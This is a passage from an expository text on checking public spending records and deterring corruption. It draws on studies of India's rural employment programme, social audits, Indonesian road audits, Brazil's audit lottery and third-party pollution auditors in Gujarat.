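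The totals differed even more. On projects that paid by the day, the records for the sampled households showed an average of 3.31 days' work per village council per day, while the households reported 0.88, or about 27% of the recorded figure. On projects that paid by output, the records showed ₹94 and the households reported ₹13, or about 14% of the recorded amount.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar distinguish theft from workers and theft from taxpayers, and illustrate both with one example. A worker works for ten days when the legal wage is ₹55 a day. The official pays her ₹45 a day and records 20 days. The government pays out ₹1,100, she receives ₹450, and he keeps ₹650. Of that, ₹100 comes out of her wages. The other ₹550 is for days she never worked, and it costs her nothing because the programme had no fixed budget. She has a reason to complain about the ₹100, if she knows the legal wage, but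 much less reason to complain about the false entry. This makes it less likely that the people named in a record will police it, because the person who knows most about a false entry may lose nothing by it.

The officials did not need workers' help either, because workers could only have supplied a signature and most could not sign their names. The economists also assumed that the people they interviewed did not know how many days the government had recorded for them, although anyone with an internet connection could have looked it up.

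On 1 May 2007 Orissa raised the legal daily wage from ₹55 to ₹70. The average wage in the official records rose sharply, though some villages kept claiming the old rate, but the average wage that workers received did not rise at all. Most workers knew about the increase, and those who knew earned no more than those who did not. In Gajapati, one of the three districts, the market wage was higher than the programme's, so officials paid workers more than the legal rate to attract them. According to local organisations, the officials recorded the legal rate and recovered the difference by inventing extra days of work.

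The officials cared about detection. The gap between recorded and reported days fell sharply on major holidays, when an entry for a day's digging would have looked odd, and officials seem to have learned to avoid those dates. The economists also estimate that the wage rise increased theft by 64% less than a temporary rise would have, because officials with more to steal in future took more care to keep their posts. That estimate is very imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 8% to 120%, but both findings fit the view that people who write records think about who might check them.

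These results have limits. The interviews took place seven to eleven months after the work, so people may have forgotten details, although they could name at least the month for 93% of the spells of work they described. The households came from a small border area in the programme's second year, when most workers there still received cash from the village council. Because the sample came from the official list, it could reveal work that never happened but not workers whom the officials had left off the list entirely. The results do show that publication alone had not prevented false entries, but nobody measured how much worse the entries would have been in a closed database.

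A national survey can cover people whom officials left out of the records. Imbert and Papp's *Estimating leakages in India's Employment Guarantee* compares the programme's official total of days worked with an estimate from the National Sample Survey, in which government interviewers ask households across India about their work. The survey estimate was only 51% of the official total in 2007–08, 71% in 2009–10 and 80% in 2011–12. The true shares may have been lower, because the survey counted days on any public works, including projects outside NREGA. Comparing totals can't identify which entries are false, and it lets errors cancel out. If officials in one district leave out 1,000 real days and officials in another invent 1,000, the official total stays the same.

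Imbert and Papp link the improvement to better monitoring and reforms to wage payments, but the improvement does not seem to have lasted. Drèze and Somanchi (2026), in *Preventing Corruption*, repeated the comparison using more recent labour force surveys and found that the confirmed share may now be as low as 40%. They warn that these surveys may not be entirely reliable on NREGA but find the evidence of renewed corruption hard to dismiss. If 40% were right for 2023–24, when the official total was 3.1 billion days, about 1.9 billion of them would have no match in the survey.

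The confirmed share rose before electronic muster rolls arrived in 2014 and fell in the years after. The software's checks evidently did not prevent the fall, though this does not show that computerisation caused it. Drèze and Somanchi blame a vicious circle of too little funding, erratic wages, discouraged workers and theft. One plausible link between discouragement and theft is that workers who give up on the programme leave behind valid job cards, which others can use.

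### Photographs as proof of attendance

In 2021 the ministry introduced a phone application, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), to get evidence directly from worksites, and made it compulsory the following year. Worksite staff had to photograph the workers at the beginning and end of each day, and the app recorded the time and place. Photographs of workers seem harder to fake than ticks on an attendance sheet.

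Some people who used the app made little effort to disguise false entries. The news site BOOM reported that a workers' union in Rajasthan had found several muster rolls with a photo of a green bush instead of the workers. The photos were time-stamped minutes apart on 17 June 2024, and someone had uploaded them almost together about four hours later. The union had also found photos of cows and ceilings, and of the same five people at different sites.

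A reviewer would reject these pictures at once, but what happened in Gambhirpur, a village in Bihar, would have been much harder to catch. After months of requests, officials assigned residents to dig a field, but an excavator dug it the night before. One resident told BOOM that the officials then photographed the residents at the finished site for the app, and that none of them was paid. The picture would have shown real workers in the right place beside fresh digging, but not that an excavator had done the work.

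On 8 July 2025 the ministry wrote to the states that misuse had "undermined the credibility" of the system. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the seven practices in the letter. Staff had uploaded unrelated pictures and old ones. The number of people in a picture did not match the number present, and the numbers of men and women were inconsistent. The same picture appeared on several rolls. Morning and afternoon pictures did not match, or nobody had uploaded an afternoon picture. The app was supposed to refuse a day's attendance if the previous afternoon's picture was missing, so staff uninstalled and reinstalled it.

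The ministry told the states to check every photograph and attendance record by hand, using existing staff in monitoring cells at state, district and block level. If each muster roll held ten workers, the 3.1 billion days recorded for 2023–24 would mean 310 million pairs of photographs a year, or about 850,000 pairs a day. Block officials with other duties probably could not look at them with much care. They also worked for the programme whose records they were checking, and some would have been checking sites their own office was responsible for.

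The ministry was also preparing to change the software so that it would produce no wage list without photographs and would calculate wages from them automatically. A worker with only one picture would receive half a day's pay, and a worker with none would receive nothing. The letter called for strict action against staff who manipulated the system, but the automatic penalty would fall on the worker. If the supervisor's phone failed in the afternoon, a woman who had dug all day for ₹300 would lose ₹150. The rule also has the same weakness as the earlier checks, because the software would test only whether two pictures exist, and a supervisor could upload any two.

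Still, the app's pictures let an activist with a computer find in minutes some frauds that outsiders could not have detected from ticks. A false tick looks exactly like a true one, but the union could see the bush in the picture.

### Open data and central control

There is a good case for the MIS. *NREGA*, a blog post by the non-profit research organisation r.i.c.e., calls the programme's data uniquely rich, current and easy to obtain among Indian government programmes. The Orissa study shows what researchers could do with them. Volunteer groups and social auditors in Andhra Pradesh also used them heavily, though most workers could not read the data.

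Payments also became easier to trace. Masiero and Maiorano explain that wages in Andhra Pradesh went to the accounts of the people on the muster roll, so a contractor who brought in his own crew could no longer simply collect the money. State politicians reportedly asked for few favours because they expected little money at a high risk. From 2012 the software generated a list of three candidates for each field assistant's post to limit political appointments, although some officials sent the list to the local politician for approval. Much of this account comes from officials describing their own system, but it is consistent with the national survey, which confirmed a growing share of the official total up to 2011–12.

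Critics object that the MIS stopped being just a record of the programme and became the means of running it, so whoever controlled the software could change the programme without changing the law. Dutta gives examples from 2016–17. The ministry blocked work for people whose electronic job cards had no photograph. To raise the share of projects completed, it pressed states to close projects and removed the option to reopen them, and Jharkhand closed thousands on which wages were still owed. The ministry formally announced none of these changes. Local staff could also use the excuse "MIS is not working", which villagers could not check. Dutta was an activist, and most of his evidence comes from Jharkhand, which had few staff and poor internet connections. But his point about control does not depend on how typical Jharkhand was, because the ministry could make the same changes everywhere at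 once.

The same control extends to what the public can see. According to Dutta, the ministry removed the MIS report on unemployment allowances, so nobody could compare what the state owed with what it paid. BOOM reports that the government has also dismantled a section of the website for workers, which had colour coding and audio clips. When Andhra Pradesh and Telangana joined the national system, their workers lost a simple search bar and had to look through several reports instead. Drèze and Rahul R. found that almost all the data from before 2014–15 have gone from the portal. They recovered the national totals from old monthly reports and other sources, but anyone repeating the Orissa comparison from the portal would find few if any of the entries that Niehaus and Sukhtankar downloaded in 2008.

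Defenders and critics agree on more than they seem to. Nikhil Shenoy of the Rajasthan union praised the earlier website for putting every stage of the programme online, and he wants that openness back. They disagree more about the muster roll. Dutta would return to blank paper sheets and use the MIS only for reporting. A supervisor could then add a worker who arrives on the second day, but he could also add a relative who did no work. Jharkhand tried something in between, keeping the electronic rolls but asking elected ward members to verify them after the supervisor had filled them in. The state also made a few block administrations pay unemployment allowances, and reports from those blocks suggested that staff became more responsive.

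A ministry could use the dashboards promised in the law that replaced NREGA to see where entries are late or inconsistent. The dashboards would not have revealed the excavator at Gambhirpur, or 15 households whose requests for work nobody had typed in.

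## Checking entries with the people they name

The people named in a record often know things about it that no other reader does. The residents of Gambhirpur knew without a dashboard that an excavator had dug their field. Lakshmi can check "six days, ₹1,800" against her memory in a few seconds, while a reader in Delhi has nothing to check it against. In the economists' terms, the entry is close to cheap talk for the distant reader but a checkable statement for her. She can check how many days she worked and how much money she received, but not whether the engineer measured the pond correctly.

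What the worker knows will deter the field assistant only if it reaches somebody who can punish him. Suppose he records six days when she worked four, and takes the ₹600 for the other two. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance she learns what he wrote, a 50% chance she then complains, and a 50% chance a complaint leads to a penalty. He has a one in eight chance of being penalised, so the penalty must exceed ₹4,800 to deter him if he cares only about money. If only one complaint in 100 leads to a penalty, the penalty must exceed ₹240,000. Because the chances multiply, a government gains little by raising one of them if another stays close to zero.

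### Telling people what they should receive

In the mid-1990s Uganda's central government paid primary schools a grant for each pupil through local officials. Reinikka and Svensson, in *The Power of Information*, report that 80% of the money did not reach the schools in 1995. At the end of 1997 the government began publishing in national newspapers the dates and amounts of the grants it sent to each district. By 2001 the share that did not reach the schools had fallen below 20%.

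The government supplied the published figures and sent the money, which passed through the officials who might steal it before it reached the school. A head teacher who read that the district had received its grant in March, but whose school had received nothing by June, could ask the district office to explain. NREGA's website gave workers a weaker check, because the local staff under suspicion had made the entries.

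A fall between two dates doesn't prove that the newspapers caused it, so Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet to measure its exposure to the campaign. Head teachers near an outlet knew more about the rules and timing of the grants, and their schools received more of the money. This is good evidence that the campaign worked if distance affected the grants only through the newspapers, but weaker evidence if schools near an outlet also benefited sooner from other reforms, perhaps because they were closer to towns.

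Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that other policies and reforms help to explain the fall in the share of money diverted. He also found that the real value of the diverted money fell by only 12% over six years. The share fell much more than the amount because the grants had grown. For example, if the government first sent 100 units and officials took 80, a 12% fall leaves about 70 units missing, or 20% of a later grant of about 352. On these rounded figures, the schools' receipts rose from 20 units to about 280.

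How much credit the newspapers deserve depends on how much of the extra money officials would otherwise have stolen. If they would have taken 80% of it, something prevented the theft of more than 200 units. If they could never have stolen more than about 70 or 80 units in total, the growth in funding alone would explain most of the fall in the percentage stolen. Dennis de Tray, in his preface to Hubbard's paper, still considers information essential to limiting theft as funding rose. A replication study, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirms that the campaign reduced theft and increased enrolment, but not that it helped pupils learn more. Hubbard suggests that the campaign became less effective over time.

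An experiment in Indonesia avoided the problem of simultaneous reforms by choosing villages at random. The country's Raskin programme ("Rice for the Poor") entitled 17.5 million poor households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. In practice, village officials also sold the rice to ineligible households and charged eligible ones 42% more than the official price, so eligible households got only about a third of the intended subsidy. Only 30% of eligible households knew they were on the official list.

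Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, worked with the government to post cards to eligible households in 378 of 572 villages, telling them that they were eligible and how much rice they could buy. The researchers surveyed households in all the villages three times over the next 18 months. Eligible households in the card villages received 26% more subsidy than those in the other villages, and ineligible households received no less, so the extra rice came out of what had gone missing. A household that had been getting a third of its entitlement would still have got only about 42% of it. But many cards never arrived, since eligible households in the card villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have received one, and the extra subsidy was worth more than seven times the cost.

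Printing the official price on the cards nearly doubled the gain. In a randomly chosen half of the card villages, organisers also posted the list of eligible households around the village and announced the cards over the mosque loudspeaker. The gain there was twice as large as in villages that only got cards by post. This was partly because more cards reached their owners, but even households that had a card gained more where the information was public. They knew their neighbours had seen the list too, which may have made it easier to complain together, and the card villages did see more protests. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the cards helped villagers bargain with their leaders, though they can't rule out that leaders also took the cards as a sign of closer supervision from above.

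This suggests that workers checking a record of public payments also need to know what they are owed. Lakshmi may see "four days, ₹1,000" and remember working four days, but she won't notice that she is ₹200 short unless she knows that the daily wage is ₹300. Information can also fail to help. In an Indian experiment cited by Banerjee and colleagues, Ravallion and colleagues showed a 25-minute video about NREGA in 40 villages chosen at random from 150. People learned more about their rights, but they received no more from the programme. This may be because the video described everyone's rights in general, while a card named its holder and gave her an official document to show to the person refusing her rice.

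Whether people can judge what they receive also matters. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, compare two experiments in which citizens met the staff who served them. In Uganda, villagers and health workers discussed the local clinic and agreed on a plan for who would do what by when. Services improved and far fewer young children died. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, similar meetings about village schools changed neither teachers' effort nor children's learning. Afridi and Iversen suggest that people may find it easier to recognise poor health care than poor teaching. The Indian meetings also lacked a binding plan, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

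### What happens in a social audit

NREGA required social audits, so it didn't rely on workers finding the website by themselves. It made the gram sabha, the assembly of a village council's adult residents, responsible for carrying out the audits. Afridi and Iversen think it unrealistic to expect villagers to organise audits without institutional support. The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), an association of workers and peasants in Rajasthan, had campaigned for such audits. Andhra Pradesh made them a routine government operation, with a former MKSS member as a consultant.

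The state first put a unit of its Rural Development Department in charge of the audits. In May 2009 it passed the work to the Society for Social Audit, Accountability and Transparency (SSAAT). *State led Social Audits* (Pande, 2022) calls SSAAT a semi-autonomous agency. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection India Case Study* concludes that the state most likely has to lead such audits for citizens to succeed against strong local elites. But those elites may include state politicians, so the arrangement depends on some part of the state being willing to expose another.

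In the procedure Afridi and Iversen describe, the auditors write to the office of the mandal, a sub-district of several village councils, to demand the muster rolls and project documents under the right to information. State and district auditors then travel to the mandal and recruit residents who have worked on the programme. In a two-day workshop, they teach these village auditors the programme's rules and how to obtain and check records.

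For about a week the teams go from house to house with the muster rolls. In Lakshmi's village, an auditor would read out "six days, 7 to 12 September, ₹1,800" and ask her whether she had worked those days and received that sum. If she said she had worked only four, the auditor would record her complaint on a standard form and support it with a sworn statement. The auditors are supposed to verify every worker's labour records, though Afridi and Iversen doubt that they always do. Technical members of the team also inspect the worksites, because auditors can't check spending on materials by asking workers about their wages.

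When the teams have covered every village council, they hold a public hearing for the whole mandal. All the officials who run the programme there must attend, and workers, auditors, elected representatives and the local postmaster usually come too. Someone reads out each complaint, the evidence is tested, and the accused official may reply. The field assistant would have to explain Lakshmi's two extra days in front of her and her neighbours. The hearing provides much of what Bovens requires of a forum, including questions, an answer and a judgement.

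The presiding officer then writes a report that names at least one official responsible for each confirmed failing. The system for acting on these reports was weak until 2010, when the state set up a vigilance cell. The cell receives the reports within days of the hearing and records what action followed, such as recovering money, suspending an official or starting a criminal case.

A house-to-house check that begins with the muster roll tests whether the entries are accurate. It can find omissions only if people missing from the roll come forward. In the first round of audits in Andhra Pradesh, an average of 15% of the labour complaints in each audit were about a failure to provide work, so the audits picked up some of the unmet demand that the website left out.

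### Four years of audits in Andhra Pradesh

Afridi and Iversen tested whether repeated audits reduced fraud. They chose 100 mandals at random in eight districts and took three village councils from each mandal. They extracted from the original Telugu audit reports every complaint that a hearing had confirmed between 2006 and 2010. This gave them 711 audits over up to three rounds. The averages for each round follow.

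| Round | Audits | Labour complaints per audit | Material complaints per audit | Spending per village council (₹ million, 2006 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 4.60 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 261 | 5.48 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 166 | 5.20 | 1.13 | 2.31 |

Labour complaints were about late or unpaid wages, refusals of work, workers who didn't exist and bribes. Material complaints were about projects that didn't exist, poor materials, bribes and missing receipts. Material complaints were much rarer but involved an average of ₹28,786, compared with ₹10,289 for labour complaints.

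Afridi and Iversen compared later audits with the first audit in the same mandal, controlling for trends over time in each district and for characteristics such as the village head's education. They did not compare audited with unaudited villages because the state had not chosen at random which places to audit early, so that comparison could have been misleading. They assumed that the first audit took officials by surprise, so its findings would roughly show how officials behaved before they expected auditors.

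Labour complaints did not fall significantly. Material complaints averaged about 0.4 per audit in the first round, and were higher than that by about 0.8 in the second and 1.3 in the third. The increase between the second and third rounds came mainly from bribes and missing receipts, which are hard for workers to detect. The average sum in a labour complaint fell between those rounds, but the result is only marginally significant, and many complaints mentioned no sum. Afridi and Iversen conclude that the audits were good at finding fraud but poor at deterring it, and that officials moved towards kinds of theft that workers could not easily see.

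The number of complaints recorded depends on the auditors as well as the officials. If officials commit ten frauds and the auditors find half of them, the report lists five. If officials commit seven three years later and better auditors find five, the count stays the same although fraud has fallen by 30%. Afridi and Iversen allow for growing skill and awareness by controlling for the year of each audit. But later rounds also happened in later years, so the controls may not completely separate the effects of round and year.

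The programme's growth is another reason for caution. Spending per village council more than doubled after the first round while total complaints rose by about a quarter, so complaints per rupee roughly halved. Afridi and Iversen reached the same conclusions when they controlled for spending, so growth alone does not explain the pattern. Still, the lack of a fall in complaints is weaker evidence against the audits than it would be if spending had stayed constant.

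Workers became better at using the audits. In the first round, they filed 80% of the complaints about labour, while the audit teams filed 80% of those about materials. By the third round, 60% of the workers' complaints about materials concerned problems that are hard to detect. The audit teams were still necessary, since most of what they reported in every round was hard to detect.

Zhao left open whether a gap in the records should count against the party that kept them. In Andhra Pradesh, auditors counted such gaps against officials, treating money spent on materials as stolen if the officials could not produce the receipts. Yet missing receipts became more common. A presumption of guilt gives officials little reason to keep receipts unless a penalty follows, and in most cases none did.

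By October 2013 the state had held someone responsible for 107,387 irregularities in the eight districts, according to its own figures. Fewer than 1% had ended in dismissal or criminal action, and more than half of those were in one district, Guntur. Another 15% had led to minor measures such as a fine, a reprimand or repayment, and about 2% to intermediate ones such as suspension. Officials had closed most of the rest with phrases like "as per rules".

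The sums involved came to ₹722 million, of which the state had recovered about 13%. Medak district recovered 35% of its share, which made up over half of the recovered money. The other seven districts together recovered about 7%. If the state had caught every theft and recovered money at the average rate, an official who took ₹10,000 could have expected to repay about ₹1,280. These figures help explain why Masiero and Maiorano found so little formal accountability among field assistants, even though the state held hearings where people accused the assistants by name.

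The hearing itself may have been some punishment for field assistants, who usually lived in the village. Afridi and Iversen doubt that public shame much affected senior officials from elsewhere, who were more likely to control spending on materials. They also found that complaints about materials rose mainly in mandals that changed their chief development officer unusually often. If the state had been removing officers because of fraud, complaints should have fallen there. They suggest that politicians may instead have used transfers to influence how the programme ran.

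### Who audits, and with whose money

Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta (2019), in *Spectators or participants*, count six rounds of audits in Andhra Pradesh since 2006, covering more than 21,000 village councils, and call it the only state to have taken steps to make audits a permanent institution. According to Afridi and Iversen, other states held audits irregularly or not at all. Some later began regular audits, but these were largely superficial and claimed to find nothing wrong. Such an audit report is itself an unverified entry, and readers learn little from seeing that a state has audited all its villages unless they also know how many households the auditors visited.

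The audits cost Andhra Pradesh only 0.5% to 1% of its annual spending on the programme. In 2012 a circular from the national ministry earmarked up to 1% of each state's programme spending for audits. The programme spent about ₹400 billion nationally in 2011–12, so the 1% limit would have allowed about ₹4 billion for audits that year.

But this means that the programme pays for its own audit. SSAAT was formally part of the department whose work it examined, although by 2013 an independent consultant ran it instead of a civil servant. "Up to 1%" also sets a maximum but no minimum. A department that disliked the findings could weaken the audits by releasing less money or releasing it late, which would mean fewer auditors and shorter visits. Andhra Pradesh avoided this for some years because its political leaders strongly supported the audits, but Afridi and Iversen question whether other states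 would have the same commitment.

### Telephoning the beneficiaries

Telangana, which separated from Andhra Pradesh in 2014, tried a quicker way of asking people what they had received. In May 2018 it began paying farmers ₹4,000 per acre, about $0.9 billion in all, to help them buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. The state printed cheques for 5.7 million farmers, and 498 agricultural officers had to distribute them, mostly at village meetings. A farmer who missed the meeting had to go to the mandal office and get two officials to sign for his cheque.

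In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) chose 122 of these officers at random. Before the distribution began, the state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would ring at least 100 farmers in each officer's area. It would ask whether and when the farmers had received their cheques and whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and the officers and their supervisors would see the results. The department did not tell the other officers about the calls. The researchers measured the effect using bank records of the cashed cheques, and the officers did not control those records.

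Where officers had not been warned, 69% of farmers cashed their cheques before the monsoon arrived on 8 June, and 83% did so eventually. The warning raised these figures by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The second increase cut the number of farmers who never got their money by 7.8%, or nearly 18,000 people. The calls cost about $36,000 and got roughly $1 million more to farmers, a cost of 3.6 cents for each extra dollar.

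The officers seem to have responded to the prospect of being checked rather than to anything the calls revealed. The improvement appeared in May, soon after the announcement. The officers received their reports in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash, and the reports had no visible effect. The calls can't have reminded many farmers to collect their money, since the call centre reached fewer than 1% of them. The announcement might have worked better if more officers had taken it in. When the researchers surveyed the officers they had warned, only 28% were sure the scheme was operating in their area, although some may have claimed ignorance to excuse poor results.

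This is the best evidence that people behave differently when they expect someone to question the beneficiaries. The state had phone numbers for only 61% of the farmers. Those without a listed number seem to have benefited about as much as the others, even though officers could see whose numbers were listed.

The method is better suited to encouraging officials than to punishing them. Farmers' answers about whether they had cashed a cheque matched the bank's records in 89% of cases. But when the researchers compared pairs of officers in the same district, the calls and the bank records ranked their performance differently in 31% of cases. Most of these mismatches came from the small samples, and about 300 completed calls per mandal would have prevented many of them. Muralidharan and colleagues would use results of this quality to decide which officers to push harder, but not to suspend or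 promote anyone.

Telephoning the workers on a muster roll may not produce the same result. Only 2% of the farmers reported paying a bribe, so the main problem was probably that officers made too little effort. An officer who skips a follow-up visit only saves himself some trouble, whereas a field assistant who stops inventing workdays loses income. A farmer without his cheque also has good reason to tell a caller, while a worker credited with two extra days has lost nothing. If the assistant invented the worker, he may also have supplied the telephone number, whereas Telangana took its numbers from a land registry that it had compiled before the payments began.

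### When the people named stay silent, or never saw what happened

A worker who depends on the field assistant for her next job takes a risk by accusing him. Afridi and Iversen warn that complaints may fall because officials have threatened the people who complained last time. A village may therefore have no complaints because its assistant is honest or because workers are afraid of him. To guard against this problem, Afridi and Iversen repeated their analysis using only irregularities that the audit teams had reported, and the results barely changed. They assumed that officials could not easily intimidate auditors, which is reasonable for the state's own staff but less so for the village auditors, who had to go on living in the same mandal.

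A worker may also lie willingly. Suppose the field assistant records six days for Lakshmi in a week when she stayed at home, and she gives him ₹1,200 of the ₹1,800 and keeps the rest. When an auditor visits and reads out the entry, she confirms it, because she would lose ₹600 by telling the truth. Both of them gain at the taxpayer's expense, and her confirmation makes the false entry look verified. The households that Niehaus and Sukhtankar interviewed in Orissa didn't behave like this, but officials there had not needed their help. If auditors routinely checked entries with workers, officials would have a reason to pay workers to confirm false ones.

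Protecting frightened workers and exposing dishonest ones require different arrangements. On a private telephone call, Lakshmi can accuse the assistant without him hearing, but she can also repeat a lie to a stranger who cannot tell it is false. At a public hearing, her neighbours can object that nobody saw her at the pond that week, but the assistant hears everyone who speaks. Auditors could interview people privately and then read out the disputed dates at the hearing without saying who had disputed them, though this would give limited protection in a work group of 15 people.

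Neither arrangement helps with events that no worker witnessed. Labourers on a village road know whether the road exists and how many days they worked on it. They are unlikely to know how many bags of cement the contractor delivered, what he charged for them or whether he mixed in too much sand. Afridi and Iversen cite work by the economist Benjamin Olken on an Indonesian road programme, where villagers' perception of corruption rose by only 0.8% when actual corruption rose by 10%. In Andhra Pradesh, complaints about spending on materials grew fastest, and at first auditors made most of them. To check this spending, someone has to compare the invoices with the supplier's books, or dig up part of the road and measure what is in it.

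## Random inspection, and who pays the inspector

Inspectors can't dig up every village road to check that the invoiced cement went into it, but they can dig up a few. If officials can't predict which ones, the threat of inspection may keep them honest about the rest. Whether it does depends on simple arithmetic and on whom the inspectors work for.

### The arithmetic of a spot check

A false entry loses money on average if p × F > g, where g is what the writer gains from the entry, p is the chance that someone detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty, including any money he must give back. If the field assistant in Lakshmi's village gains ₹1,000 from a false entry and faces a penalty of ₹5,000, he breaks even when p is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%. An assistant who cares only about money will cheat if p is lower than that.

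The probability p can be no higher than the share of entries that an inspector checks, and it is lower if she misses some false ones. If she checks a quarter of the entries but recognises only half of the false ones she sees, p is 12.5%. The expected penalty is then ₹625, which is less than the gain from cheating.

If a share q of the entries is false and the inspector checks n entries at random, each check has a chance of 1 − q of landing on a true entry. The chance that all n entries are true is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 2% of entries false, 100 checks find at least one 87% of the time, and the inspector needs 149 checks for a 95% chance. The length of the log hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample, so 149 checks do about as well on a million entries as on ten thousand.

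These figures assume that checking a false entry always reveals that it is false. If checks would miss half of the false entries, perhaps because the worker has agreed to confirm them, q is in effect 1%. The chance of finding at least one false entry in 100 checks then drops to 63%, and a 95% chance requires 299 checks.

Random inspection may deter nobody even when it is likely to find a false entry. If a log of 10,000 entries contains 200 false ones, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them and will include two on average. If each false entry is worth ₹1,000 to the writer and he pays ₹5,000 for each one found, he can expect to lose ₹10,000 of his ₹200,000 gain. But if finding one leads to a check of the whole log, each of the 200 has an 87% chance of discovery, and a penalty of ₹1,200 per entry is enough to make them unprofitable. A careful writer might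 respond by cheating less instead of stopping. With only 20 false entries, the chance that the sample includes one falls to 18%, so they would still be profitable at a penalty of ₹5,000 each.

All these checks start from an entry, so they test accuracy but not completeness. To test completeness, the inspector must start from events in the world. She might stop at a pond one morning without warning, write down who is digging, and look for their names on the muster roll a week later. The same formula applies, so if the log omits 2% of events, 149 events chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one missing from the log. But choosing events at random is difficult without a full list of them. For example, an inspector who picks ponds from the programme's website will never visit one that the website omits.

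### Core samples from village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of inspection in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and wrote the accounts. The average project cost about $8,900. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

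To measure theft, Olken needed figures that the village teams did not control. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village and asked workers about their wages. Olken counted the difference between the village's reported spending and this independent estimate as missing money. Some material always blows off a truck or settles into the ground, so the team built four 60-metre test roads without any theft and measured how much material the engineers failed to find. The estimated total of missing money depends heavily on the correction for this loss, but the comparison between groups of villages depends on it much less.

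In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were about eight percentage points, though one was 4.8 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The money went missing through inflated quantities, with villages paying roughly the market price for rock that never reached the road. Inflated quantities are harder to detect than inflated prices, because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but it takes an engineer to measure how much was delivered once workers have spread it.

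The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than what the auditors did once they arrived. Some villages had one audit during construction and another afterwards, while others had only one, after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money disappeared even when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In 38% of villages the team had not followed the rules for inviting bids, and in 17% it lacked enough receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but a prosecutor could do little with it. Olken had raised the chance of an inspection to 100%, but the chance of punishment was still far lower. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had the most to lose from a public reading of the findings,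 and the missing share fell to about 6% in the audited villages they ran.

The auditors might also have taken bribes. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a poverty research centre, notes that people often considered the audit agency corrupt. Olken compared the auditors' marks with those his own engineers gave on an identical checklist, and the two agreed to some extent. Villages whose paperwork the auditors marked higher also had less money missing. The auditors evidently did not take bribes for every report, but they may have taken them for some.

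Olken also tried using the villagers as inspectors. In some villages, his staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the team accounted for its spending, and in others the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the missing share fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. They reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up a much larger part of the budget. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, whereas a villager who quarrels with the team over gravel shares the benefit with the whole village. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Where neighbourhood heads did so, they seem to have given the forms to people who already liked the project.

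In a later analysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) separated Olken's villages by whether they also faced an audit. They found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in villages with one. If they are right, Olken's average understated what villagers can achieve on their own, and villagers who expect professional auditors may leave the checking to them. A government that adds audits to public meetings should then expect less than the sum of the two effects.

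### A lottery for municipal audits

Auditing every project was possible in an experiment, but few governments could afford it across a country. Brazil uses a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, a brief from a research network, describes the programme, which began in 2003. After each monthly draw, federal auditors inspected the accounts and the finished public works of the selected municipalities, then put their report online and sent it to the media.

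*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had already been audited with those being audited for the first time, which was possible because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The sample included 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

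The fall in Java from 27.7% to 19.2% was a reduction of about 30%. The two studies measured corruption differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the deterrence condition implies a smaller effect in Brazil. Officials in Java knew that the road they were building would be audited, whereas a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited knew only that the lottery might draw it again.

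The studies also differ on what officials feared. Olken's village heads seem to have worried most about elections. Avis and colleagues estimate, using a model of how politicians behave, that most of the Brazilian reduction came from politicians' greater fear of consequences other than losing votes. This estimate depends on the model as well as the data, but it is consistent with the rise in legal action, and it suggests that publishing audit reports achieves more where prosecutors also read them.

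### When the audited party pays the auditor

The auditors in Java and Brazil worked for the government. But in many markets, the party under inspection chooses and pays its own inspector, as companies do with their financial auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such an arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and then tested a change to it in an experiment.

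In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required plants with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The auditor sent the readings to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

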